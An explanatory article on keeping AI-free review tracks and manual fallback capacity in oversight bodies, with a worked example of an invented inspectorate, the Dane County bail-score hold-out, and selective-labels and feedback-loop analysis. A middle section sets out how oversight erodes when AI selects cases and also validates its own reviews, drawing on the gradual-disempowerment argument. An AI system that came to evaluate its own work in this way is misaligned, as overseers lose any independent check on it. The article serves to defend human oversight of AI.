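# AI-free review tracks and manual fallback capacity in oversight bodies

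## What an AI-free track is and what it guards against

An oversight body is an organisation that checks the conduct of others against a standard and can attach consequences to what it finds. Examples include drug regulators, tax agencies, courts, public auditors and election offices. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose cases, sift evidence and draft results. An AI-free track is a set of inspections, case reviews or analyses that such a body deliberately and continuously does without AI. Its results can serve as a benchmark for measuring how well the AI-assisted work performs. The track can also support a fallback, meaning the ability to carry on essential work without AI at a stated volume, quality and speed.

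An AI-free track must be kept on purpose and continuously. An office that has not yet automated part of its work also has unaided cases, but it will lose them when it buys software for that part. A trial that compares people with a new tool before launch gives only one measurement, for the version on sale at the time.

AI-assisted review is review in which AI helps to select the case, gather or analyse evidence, or draft the finding, even if a person signs it. US federal policy draws a narrower line, reserving its strictest safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the "principal basis" for an outcome. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies removed 32 uses from the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the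 agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, offered a simpler test: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is better here because a triage tool may decide nothing about a low-ranked report and still be the reason nobody ever reads it.

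### How far AI has entered oversight work

The use of AI at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and inspects the plants that make them, is well documented. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text. The agency said at the launch that staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and identify high-priority inspection targets. By December, according to the FDA, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily. The agency had also added AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for work that included pre-market reviews and inspections.

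Version 4.0 followed in May 2026, alongside a platform called HALO that merged more than 40 data sources, systems and portals. Before then, staff had to give Elsa documents themselves. The chief AI officer said in the FDA announcement that now "Elsa sits on top of our data", and he expected it soon to become the main way into the agency's systems. Reviewers who only draft with an assistant can keep working during an outage, but those who reach their files through it cannot unless the agency keeps the older routes open.

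AI also affects where FDA inspectors go and how long they stay. Since April 2026 the agency has piloted one-day visits to sites that AI has identified as low-risk, using criteria such as product type and inspection history. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*, a law firm's briefing, reports more than 40 such visits and says inspectors may extend one once they are on site. One official said in May that an inspection driven entirely by AI remains theoretical, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that officials also said AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out for the future. The one-day visit is still AI-assisted review, because AI helped to pick the site and therefore the initial length of the visit.

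The FDA says that human experts verify what Elsa produces. They have had things to catch: some users found that early versions invented studies or misdescribed real ones, as Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, relates. Athni also points out that verification takes people, and that the FDA's parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 before it began to rehire some of them in May. The commissioner and the chief AI officer who drove the programme have since left. The acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports. (Readers of recent US documents will meet the same technology under another name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the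 FDA (2026) notes that the order borrows the existing legal definition.)

Courts have adopted AI less extensively. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. More than 60% of those who answered had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Legal research was the most common use. Fewer than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions or to draft and edit documents, as Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports. Only 112 of the 502 judges sampled replied, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), which gives the 60% figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points either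 way. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that judges interested in AI were more likely to reply.

Judges' use of AI for drafting may be increasing. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges trying AI on jury instructions and procedural histories, and one judge who used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

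Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, banned AI from his chambers after blaming an intern's use of it for a flawed June 2025 opinion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that 20% of judges in the survey said they formally prohibit AI and 24.1% said they had no official policy. Such a ban is deliberate and continuous, so it comes close to an AI-free track, but a judge adopts it to keep errors out of his own chambers. It becomes a benchmark only if someone compares the results with those of chambers that use AI and accounts for the other ways in which cautious judges probably differ from the rest.

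Forty-one US government agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, which Brookings puts at 69% above the year before. The size of the increase is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives it as 105%, because it starts from a lower total for 2024. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's reporting had changed, not its actual use. The lists also undercount uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the lists, lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in consolidated form. An agency therefore need not list each thing a reviewer does with a general chatbot as a separate use.

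In these lists, agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeal procedures behind their high-impact uses of AI. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. The agencies may still be running those checks, but an outsider cannot tell.

### Three failures

Reliance on AI exposes an oversight body to three failures. The AI can become unavailable, it can become wrong or slanted, and the staff can lose the skill to work without it. An invented inspectorate will illustrate the differences from here on. It handles 20,000 cases a year with 50 full-time reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours. A case takes 4 hours with AI and 10 hours without. With AI, the caseload therefore takes 80,000 hours a year, which is all the time the reviewers have.

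If the AI becomes unavailable, through a technical fault, a contract dispute or a supplier's withdrawal of the kind seen in 2026, everyone notices the same morning. Working unaided, the 50 reviewers can close 8,000 cases a year, 40% of the load, so the backlog grows by 1,000 cases a month. When the AI comes back, they have no spare hours to clear it. The inspectorate would need 125 reviewers to handle all 20,000 cases unaided, and no finance ministry will pay for that many as insurance. A fallback helps by setting out in advance which cases come first, who takes them and to what standard. A benchmark does not help during an outage, except that the people who produce it are already working without the AI.

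An AI that is wrong can go unnoticed. Suppose that 2,000 of the inspectorate's 20,000 cases involve a serious breach and that AI-assisted review finds 1,600 of them. The supplier then updates the model, and the number found drops to 1,200. Cases still take 4 hours and a person still signs each one. The annual report shows the breach rate falling from 8% to 6%, and the director may conclude that the industry has improved. She cannot tell from the AI-assisted figures whether firms are behaving better or the review has got worse. If reviewers working without AI on randomly drawn cases still find breaches at last year's rate, she has reason to suspect the tool. An AI-free track can serve as a benchmark for detecting this failure, but only to the extent that people and AI do not miss the same things.

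The error may also lean in one direction, against one group or in favour of firms whose paperwork suits the model. People who are wrongly accused at least know that they are innocent, though this doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Bhardwaj's *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice* describes a Dutch risk-scoring system that picked out families as likely benefit fraudsters and fed its assessments into automated repayment orders, which ruined innocent households. When AI misses a breach, there is no such victim to object, and the firm has no reason to report the mistake. Using AI to target inspections can hide the mistake further. If it wrongly rates a plant as low-risk, inspectors make a shorter visit, which tends to find less, and the lack of findings then seems to confirm the rating.

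Reviewers lose skill over years. Athni fears that FDA reviewers who rely on AI for synthesis and analysis will have less direct contact with the primary evidence and, over time, become less able to spot errors on their own. Medicine already provides some evidence for this concern. In the inspectorate, the figure of 10 hours for an unaided case assumes that reviewers are in practice. If a few years of AI-assisted work raise it to 14 hours, the fallback capacity shrinks from 8,000 cases a year to about 5,700, while the continuity plan still lists 8,000. The plan's figure will stay accurate only if reviewers practice regularly and are tested on what they can do unaided.

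The other two protections also depend on practice. Reviewers who have lost their skill make a poor fallback, and their results make a misleading benchmark, because a gap between the tracks might reflect their decline rather than the AI's quality. Only the reviewers who work on an AI-free track get practice from it. If the same five people in a group of 50 do all the unaided cases, the other 45 lose their skill just as they would have without the track.

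### When a body sees only through AI

A larger worry than undetected errors is that people could lose control of their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI rebelling or seizing power. In its account, economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because these systems could not run without human work and judgment. For example, an official could refuse an order, and a state that taxed its citizens needed them to prosper. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people in one function after another, even though each replacement can look like a sensible improvement at the time.

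Two steps in the argument concern oversight. First, AI-driven decisions in government may become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review that does happen "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Second, anyone who tries to measure how far a system has drifted from human interests will often lack an external reference point.

In the inspectorate's routine work, AI proposes the cases, summarises the files and drafts the findings. When the director asks whether the reviews are any good, an analyst answers using the same AI and the record of cases it proposed. If the AI tends to miss one type of breach, those cases seldom reach a reviewer and barely enter the statistics, so the evaluation does not detect the problem. The reviewer's signature offers little protection, because the reviewer judges the file as the AI has presented it. A real agency can move some way towards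 this arrangement without anyone proposing it. In December 2025, the FDA's list of tasks for its new AI agents included both pre-market review and "review validation". An AI-free track gives the director a source of information that does not pass through the AI.

People outside oversight bodies also catch errors, but unevenly. Courts have appeals, regulators hear from injured patients and the press, and lawyers in the case spotted the errors in Neals's opinion. A litigant has a strong motive to read an opinion closely, but nobody has the same motive to study an inspection that found nothing. When harm reveals a missed breach, it is too late to prevent that harm. Bloomberg Law also reports that lawyers have adopted AI faster than courts, and a lawyer who checks an AI-drafted opinion with a similar AI is a weaker check than one who reads it.

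Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious objection to a forecast about civilisation, but it is much weaker against the same argument applied to a single inspectorate. That version requires no further progress, only that the AI tool is sometimes wrong and the inspectorate has no other way to check.

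The authors expect remedies that restrict AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. An AI-free track is one such restriction. In the inspectorate, each case done without AI takes as long as two and a half cases done with it, and a manager with a backlog will see that lost time every month, long before the track has caught anything.

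## Choosing a design: double review, hold-out, rotation or reserve

The right design for an AI-free track depends on what the oversight body wants from it. A few reviewers are enough for a benchmark, but their cases must be drawn at random and their results must be comparable with those of AI-assisted review. That requires the same standard, the same way of recording findings and reviewers of similar ability. A fallback needs enough people to handle the essential caseload, and they need access to the data and working tools while the AI is down. If the aim is to maintain skills, each reviewer needs practice in working without AI.

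If the director of the invented inspectorate makes two of her 50 reviewers full-time specialists in unaided work, they close 320 cases a year, at 10 hours a case and 1,600 hours each. Drawing those cases at random gives her a benchmark, although its precision is a separate question. The other 48 reviewers get no practice. If their unaided cases come to take 14 hours each, the office can close only about 90 more cases a year during an outage than if all 50 had lost practice. The benchmark is also weakened by reflecting the habits of two people who, after a few years, will be better at unaided work than their colleagues.

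She could instead spread the 320 cases over all 50 reviewers, giving each six or seven cases, or 64 hours of work, a year. In theory, the office would close 480 fewer cases a year under either design than it would with AI throughout, or 2.4% of its load.

### Four designs

In a double review, two people handle the same case separately. One works with AI as usual. The other starts from the original file, without AI and without knowing what the first has found. Both record their findings before a third person compares them and settles any disagreement on the evidence. The office learns, case by case, which breaches each method missed. This takes 10 hours on top of the ordinary review, plus the third person's time. The design suits documents better than site visits or hearings, because a plant that failed its first inspection may have cleaned up before the second, and a court cannot sentence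 someone twice.

A property tax experiment in Senegal's capital came close to this design. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) varied how much officials or algorithms determined each property's value, then compared the results with values from real estate assessors. The algorithms were more accurate, and rules alone beat a mixture of rules and official discretion. The researchers attributed the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion. Because the assessors were independent of both methods, the comparison could reveal officials' errors as readily as the software's.

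A randomised hold-out gives each case only one review. The office randomly selects some cases for its ordinary reviewers to handle without AI output, and an analyst compares the average results with those of the other cases. Each selected case takes the inspectorate 6 extra hours, because a 10-hour unaided review replaces a 4-hour one with AI output. The office learns whether the two ways of working differ on average, but not which breaches either of them missed.

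Medical statisticians also have a use for hold-outs when updating risk scores. When doctors act on a score, they prevent some of the harm it predicted, so a model retrained on the results can underestimate those patients' risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score from some patients to obtain data unaffected by its use. A larger hold-out improves the next version of the score but leaves more people without the current one. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) treats this trade-off as a question for medical ethics as well as statistics. An inspectorate faces the same choice if its AI catches more breaches, because some breaches by firms in the hold-out will then go undetected.

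Under rotation, every reviewer does a set amount of unaided work, as scattered cases or in blocks of a week or so. Senegal's tax administration has done something similar for one step, choosing whom to audit. According to *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), each inspector chose 45% of her own desk audits, another 45% were selected by risk score, and the remaining 10% were selected at random. Every inspector therefore kept practising selection, and the agency could compare the methods.

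*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports an experiment covering the annual audit programme, in which audits chosen by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors. Another version of the paper gives 89%. The size of the gap evidently depends on the analysis, but the inspectors did better in both versions. An agency that had let the algorithm choose every audit could not have made this comparison.

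Rotation can delay cases if the office also assigns reviewers at random. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which analysts received case lists from either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, because managers had been matching complex cases with experienced analysts and the algorithm disrupted that matching. The inspectorate can avoid this by choosing at random which cases are reviewed without AI and having managers assign the reviewers, using the same rule for cases with and without AI.

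A standby reserve is a group of people, retired or doing other work, whom the office can call in during an outage. They need current credentials, access to the files that does not depend on the AI, and regular refresher practice. In an outage the inspectorate's backlog grows by 1,000 cases a month. Twenty-five reservists working full time at 10 hours a case would close about 330 cases a month, so the backlog would still grow by about 670. In normal times the office cannot use a reserve to measure anything about the AI unless the reservists practise on randomly drawn live cases.

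The table compares the designs for the inspectorate, assuming 320 unaided cases a year for the first three and 40 hours of practice a year for each of 25 reservists.

| Design | What it measures | What it preserves | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | Which breaches each way of working misses on the same case | Skill of those who do the unaided reviews | 3,200 hours (800 AI-assisted cases), plus time to settle disagreements |
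| Randomised hold-out | Average difference between aided and unaided work | Skill of those who receive the held-out cases | 1,920 hours (480 AI-assisted cases) |
| Rotation | Same as a hold-out if chance picks the cases; otherwise little | Some practice for all 50 reviewers, and working routes to the files | 1,920 hours, more if reviewers are rusty, plus scheduling |
| Standby reserve | Little in normal times | Extra capacity in an outage | 1,000 hours of paid practice, plus retainers, access and equipment |

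These designs work well together. The inspectorate could hold out 320 random cases, rotate them among all 50 reviewers, and then give 40 of those cases a second, AI-assisted review. The second review would add only 4 hours per case because the longer, unaided review would already be done. The combined design would take 2,080 hours, enough time for 520 AI-assisted cases, and would provide a benchmark, some case-by-case detail and practice for every reviewer. A reserve is worth adding where the work cannot wait, for example where the law sets a deadline for releasing a detainee or approving a medicine.

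### A hold-out in a Wisconsin court

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised hold-out in its criminal court from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to test whether a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), would improve bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge (formally a court commissioner) decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. The PSA is a fixed formula rather than a modern AI model. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, of new criminal activity and of new violent criminal activity. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

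*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple procedure. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

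*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judge was no more lenient or severe overall, granting 705 signature bonds in each group.

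It is harder to establish whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody learns how a person held on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes are observed. Randomisation partly solves it. Because cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. If the score helped the judge to spot them, a smaller share of cases in the group with the score should end in a signature bond followed by new criminal activity. Imai and colleagues' counts show that 202 of 948 cases with the score ended that way (21.3%), against 211 of 943 without it (22.4%). Signature bonds with no new criminal activity made up 53.1% of cases with the score and 52.4% without it. Both differences favour the score, but they are well within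 what chance would produce.

With slightly updated data and a more refined method, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. Their method estimates the difference in error rate between the judge with the score and the judge without it, but not either error rate itself. They could also set limits on how the score would have done alone, and found that it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. In the 2025 version of the paper, they calculate that, for new criminal activity, the unaided judge is preferable to the score alone if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an offence. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the score. That result is weak evidence about current models, but a court could rerun the comparison with a newer one on the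 same held-out cases.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed the interim findings. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest rating for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But new criminal activity did not change significantly (28% of cases with the score, 27% without), nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The researchers' best guesses are that the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

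The hold-out made very little difference to the judge's time, because it only withheld a printout. An office that withholds a tool which does 60% of the work, as in the inspectorate, will need far more staff time. The court also withheld the score from prosecutors and defence lawyers in the odd-numbered cases, so they could not quote it in the hearing. The same judge decided both kinds of case, which removes differences between judges but creates a risk that a judge who sees the score in half of her cases might learn to imitate it in the rest. The researchers limited this risk by analysing only each person's first arrest in the study, and they found no sign of spillover.

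A county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), announced that the hold-out would end and that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results arrived four years later. Until then, the county used the score without knowing whether it worked, and it had no unaided cases left with which to detect any change. The Dane County Community Justice Council did accept the finding, and its *Pretrial Services Subcommittee* (2025) records that the score "did not have an effect". The trial tested whether the score worked when the county adopted it, and a continuing hold-out of even one case in 20 would have let the county keep testing this.

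### Which stages to keep free of AI

An office can use AI at any stage of a case, from selection through evidence gathering, analysis and drafting to decision. It can check the selection stage alone at modest cost by adding random cases to the ones that the AI picks. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this for advances, the early payments that new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit can request. A machine learning model refers high-risk requests to staff, and the department mixes in a control group. The department doesn't show staff a risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024–25 as a random sample.

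That ratio compares two ways of choosing cases but does not measure how much fraud gets through. A model that flags the riskiest 5% of requests, and finds fraud among them at three times the average rate, catches only 15% of all fraud. DWP does not publish how many requests its model flags. The department's top official, Schofield (2025), told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. It infers the level from wider statistics, which put fraud and error on advances between £0 and £60 million for the year.

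If AI gathers the evidence, a reviewer may never see an invoice that reveals a breach. The invoice will be in the file if AI only does the analysis, but the AI's summary may leave it out or explain it away. Most of a reviewer's skill lies in gathering and analysing evidence, so a track that leaves these stages to AI preserves little of that skill. Using AI to draft matters less when the track serves as a benchmark, provided the reviewer records a finding before AI works on the text. But the case still counts as AI-assisted review, and the office would lose practice in writing findings that can survive an appeal.

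Keeping only the decision free of AI is the cheapest option and the one that looks most like human control. A person reads the file the AI prepared and decides alone. Suppose that the inspectorate's AI-assisted reviews miss 400 serious breaches a year, and that in 300 of them the AI left the decisive evidence out of the file. People deciding from those files can catch at most the other 100, however careful they are. The benchmark will show close agreement between the two tracks because both use the same incomplete files. During an AI outage, reviewers will also have no file to decide from.

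Even the other 100 are hard to recover if the reviewer has already seen the AI's conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI's output and concludes that it is hard to help them when they know the AI is usually right.

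One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. With little extra work, this also lets the office compare decisions made before and after the recommendation in each case. The comparison measures only the AI's influence on the decision, because the AI may already have supplied the evidence and analysis. Unaided reviewers have to start from the original records if the office wants a manual fallback, wants to maintain reviewers' skills, or wants a benchmark that can detect missing evidence. Keeping AI output from reaching those reviewers by other routes requires separate rules.

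### When firms use AI and reviewers do not

A critic could object that unaided reviewers are the wrong people to check firms that use AI, because such firms can file more documents, and more complicated ones, than a person can read. DWP already faces a problem of volume. It provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), it rejected checking every claimant's evidence before payment as inefficient for staff and burdensome for honest claimants.

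The inspectorate can review 40% of its cases without AI, and only 20% if firms' use of AI doubles the number of filings, so it cannot maintain a full manual fallback. It can still maintain one for the most urgent cases, with an order of priority agreed in advance. Higher volume has much less effect on a benchmark, because an estimate from 320 random cases is about as precise for 40,000 filings as for 20,000. Reviewers can also maintain their skills, since the amount of practice each one needs does not grow with the number of filings.

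Complexity is the more serious difficulty. Suppose a firm submits a 5,000-page safety file that AI helped to write. At two minutes a page, a reviewer with 10 hours can read 300 pages, or 6% of it. She can't judge the whole file, but she can pick 20 claims at random and trace each one to a laboratory record, a bank statement or a valve on the factory floor. This benchmark can show whether the AI-assisted reviewers were right about those 20 claims, but not whether they understood how the parts of the file fit together. More time per case helps with some files. If no person could do an analysis in any reasonable time, there is no unaided skill to preserve, and the continuity plan should list that analysis as work that stops when the AI is unavailable.

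Unaided people also make mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judging, lists anchoring, hindsight and confirmation bias among judges, and extreme differences between judges in asylum cases, even when cases were assigned at random. The Senegalese experiments suggest that how far unaided decisions can serve as a yardstick depends on the task, since officials there were better than algorithms at choosing audits but worse at valuing property.

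## Picking the cases: why some must be chosen at random

An unaided reviewer can find breaches only in the cases she receives. Suppose the inspectorate supervises 100,000 firms and its AI proposes which 20,000 to review each year. If the director draws her 320 unaided cases from that list, she can learn how well AI-assisted review handles those 20,000 firms, but nothing about the other 80,000. The sample still depends on AI even if people review it unaided, because the AI determined which firms anyone examines.

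### Selective labels

She cannot learn about the other 80,000 firms from past records either, because of the selective labels problem that also complicated the Dane County bail trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as Y = Z × Y\*. For an inspectorate, Y\* is 1 if a firm is actually in breach and 0 if not, Z is 1 if someone inspected the firm and 0 if nobody did, and Y is what the records contain. A zero in the records can mean either a clean firm or one that nobody inspected. Suppose reviewers find 1,600 breaches among the 20,000 firms on the list. Even if they missed none, the total for all 100,000 firms could be anything from 1,600 to 81,600.

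A model trained on past inspection records learns only about the kinds of firm that inspectors used to visit. If they rarely visited small importers, the model has few examples of breaches by these firms and may rank them as low-risk for that reason alone. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, which they call verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients go on to have the definitive test.

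*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a partial way round the problem, called contraction, which avoids guessing how detained people would have behaved. It relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. For example, two bail judges might each receive 100 similar defendants, with one releasing 90 and the other 80. The court can observe how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved. A researcher uses the model to pick the 10 riskiest of them, treats those 10 as detained, and counts the offences committed by the remaining 80. If they committed fewer offences than the 80 people the strict judge released, the model has done better than that judge at the same release rate.

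In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges in this way to study bail cases from New York City. They estimated that following a model's ranking could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without detaining more people. This estimate assumes that the model decides alone. The Dane County trial gave a simpler score to a judge who was free to ignore it, and found no significant gain.

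Contraction can test a model only on people whom the lenient judge released. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same limit from his work for a small-loans company. He could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer approved and the software would have refused, but there were no repayments to look up for loans that an officer refused and the software would have approved. He notes that data from both halves of a randomised trial narrow the uncertainty further than contraction does but cannot remove it.

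Inspectorates face much more of this uncertainty than courts. About three-quarters of the Dane County cases ended in a signature bond, so the researchers could see how most defendants behaved after release. By contrast, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). No OSHA inspector visits nearly enough sites to serve as the equivalent of the lenient judge.

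The usual statistical corrections for a skewed sample don't help much either. They assume that every case had some chance of entering the data, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because some cases seem so obvious that people always decide them the same way. An office can meet this assumption for this year's firms by giving each one some chance of selection, but it can't do so retroactively for last year's.

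### How a small difference runs away

The damage grows when an office uses its findings to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn model from probability theory. Suppose an urn contains red balls for violations recorded in the North district and black balls for those recorded in the South. Each day an inspector draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If she finds a violation there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

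When the two districts have the same violation rate, early luck determines the long-run split of visits. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in North and 11% in South, Ensign and colleagues prove that South's share of visits eventually approaches 100%.

This happens because the office counts its own past visits as evidence. If the urn contains N red and S black balls, the chance that the next ball added is red is 0.10N / (0.10N + 0.11S), which multiplies each district's violation rate by the number of balls it already has. To learn the true rates, the office would need that chance to be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.11), whatever the urn contains.

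The table shows an office that makes 1,000 visits a year and divides them in proportion to the previous year's findings. The office starts with an even split, and all figures are averages.

| Year | Visits to North | Visits to South | Violations found in North | Violations found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
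| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The split was right in year 2, because South has 52.4% of the violations when the office visits both districts equally. From year 3, the office wrongly treats all of South's extra findings as a sign of worse behaviour, when some of them come from the extra visits. Its performance figures don't reveal the mistake, because total findings rise from 105 to 110 a year even as the office learns less about North. By year 50, there is a 39% chance that the nine visits to North find nothing, which would leave the office with no findings to justify going back.

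The speed of this drift depends on how quickly the office discards old findings. The office in the table uses only one year's findings. If it kept every ball, starting with 50 of each colour, the urn would contain more than a trillion before South had 90% of them. The proof therefore has little bearing on an office that faces such a small difference and plans from its complete records. It is more relevant to software that learns only from recent data, such as the 180-day window Ensign and colleagues used in one of their simulations.

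Complaints from the public reduce the drift, because they can come from districts that no inspector visits. But Ensign and colleagues found that mixing complaints with inspectors' findings still produces the wrong split.

Their correction is to discard findings in proportion to each district's share of visits. If a district gets 90% of visits, the office ignores 90% of the violations found there when it plans the next round. In year 10 of the table, it would keep 29.8% of South's findings, or 23, and 70.2% of North's, or about 21. Those numbers are in the true ratio of 11 to 10, so the next year's visits would return to 524 for South and 476 for North. To avoid discarding data, the office can instead divide each district's findings by that district's share of visits, which gives about 100 for North and 110 for South. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator,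 since 1952. It stops working if a district's share of visits reaches zero, because there are no findings to divide.

### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) had already shown a feedback loop of this kind using real police records. Lum and Isaac ran drug crime records from Oakland, California, through the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that recommends where police should patrol. For comparison, they used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that the police records contained about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the researchers assumed that the extra patrols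 found extra crime, the algorithm recommended those places even more strongly.

Ensign and colleagues reused these data to compare the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. The estimated rates of drug use were far closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first area. When the simulation used only crimes that patrols discovered, the uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol to the first area. The corrected urn settled close to 61%.

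No police force acted on these predictions. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac's study did not use actual PredPol predictions, and that few independent reviews existed because the companies had not released their raw data. The estimates of drug use also place each crime at the user's home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the research group behind the study, defends this by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It also correctly says that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates, since the loop requires only that patrols find additional crime where they go. But the claim that police were looking in the wrong places does depend on the estimates.

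A newer simulation suggests that the problem extends beyond Oakland and PredPol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several systems in Baltimore and found that they distributed police less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

### Giving every case a known chance

The remedy is a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection above zero, though the chances need not be equal. To estimate the total number of breaches, the office divides the number it finds at each firm by that firm's chance of selection and adds up the results. A sampled firm with a 1-in-625 chance represents itself and 624 others that were equally likely to be picked, so each breach found there counts as 625.

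Suppose the inspectorate divides its 100,000 firms into three groups using the AI's risk score. It draws 320 firms at random, half of them from the AI's list, and has people review them without AI.

| Group | Firms | Firms drawn | Weight of each firm | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI's list | 20,000 | 160 | 125 | 16 | 2,000 |
| Medium risk | 30,000 | 80 | 375 | 4 | 1,500 |
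| Low risk | 50,000 | 80 | 625 | 1 | 625 |
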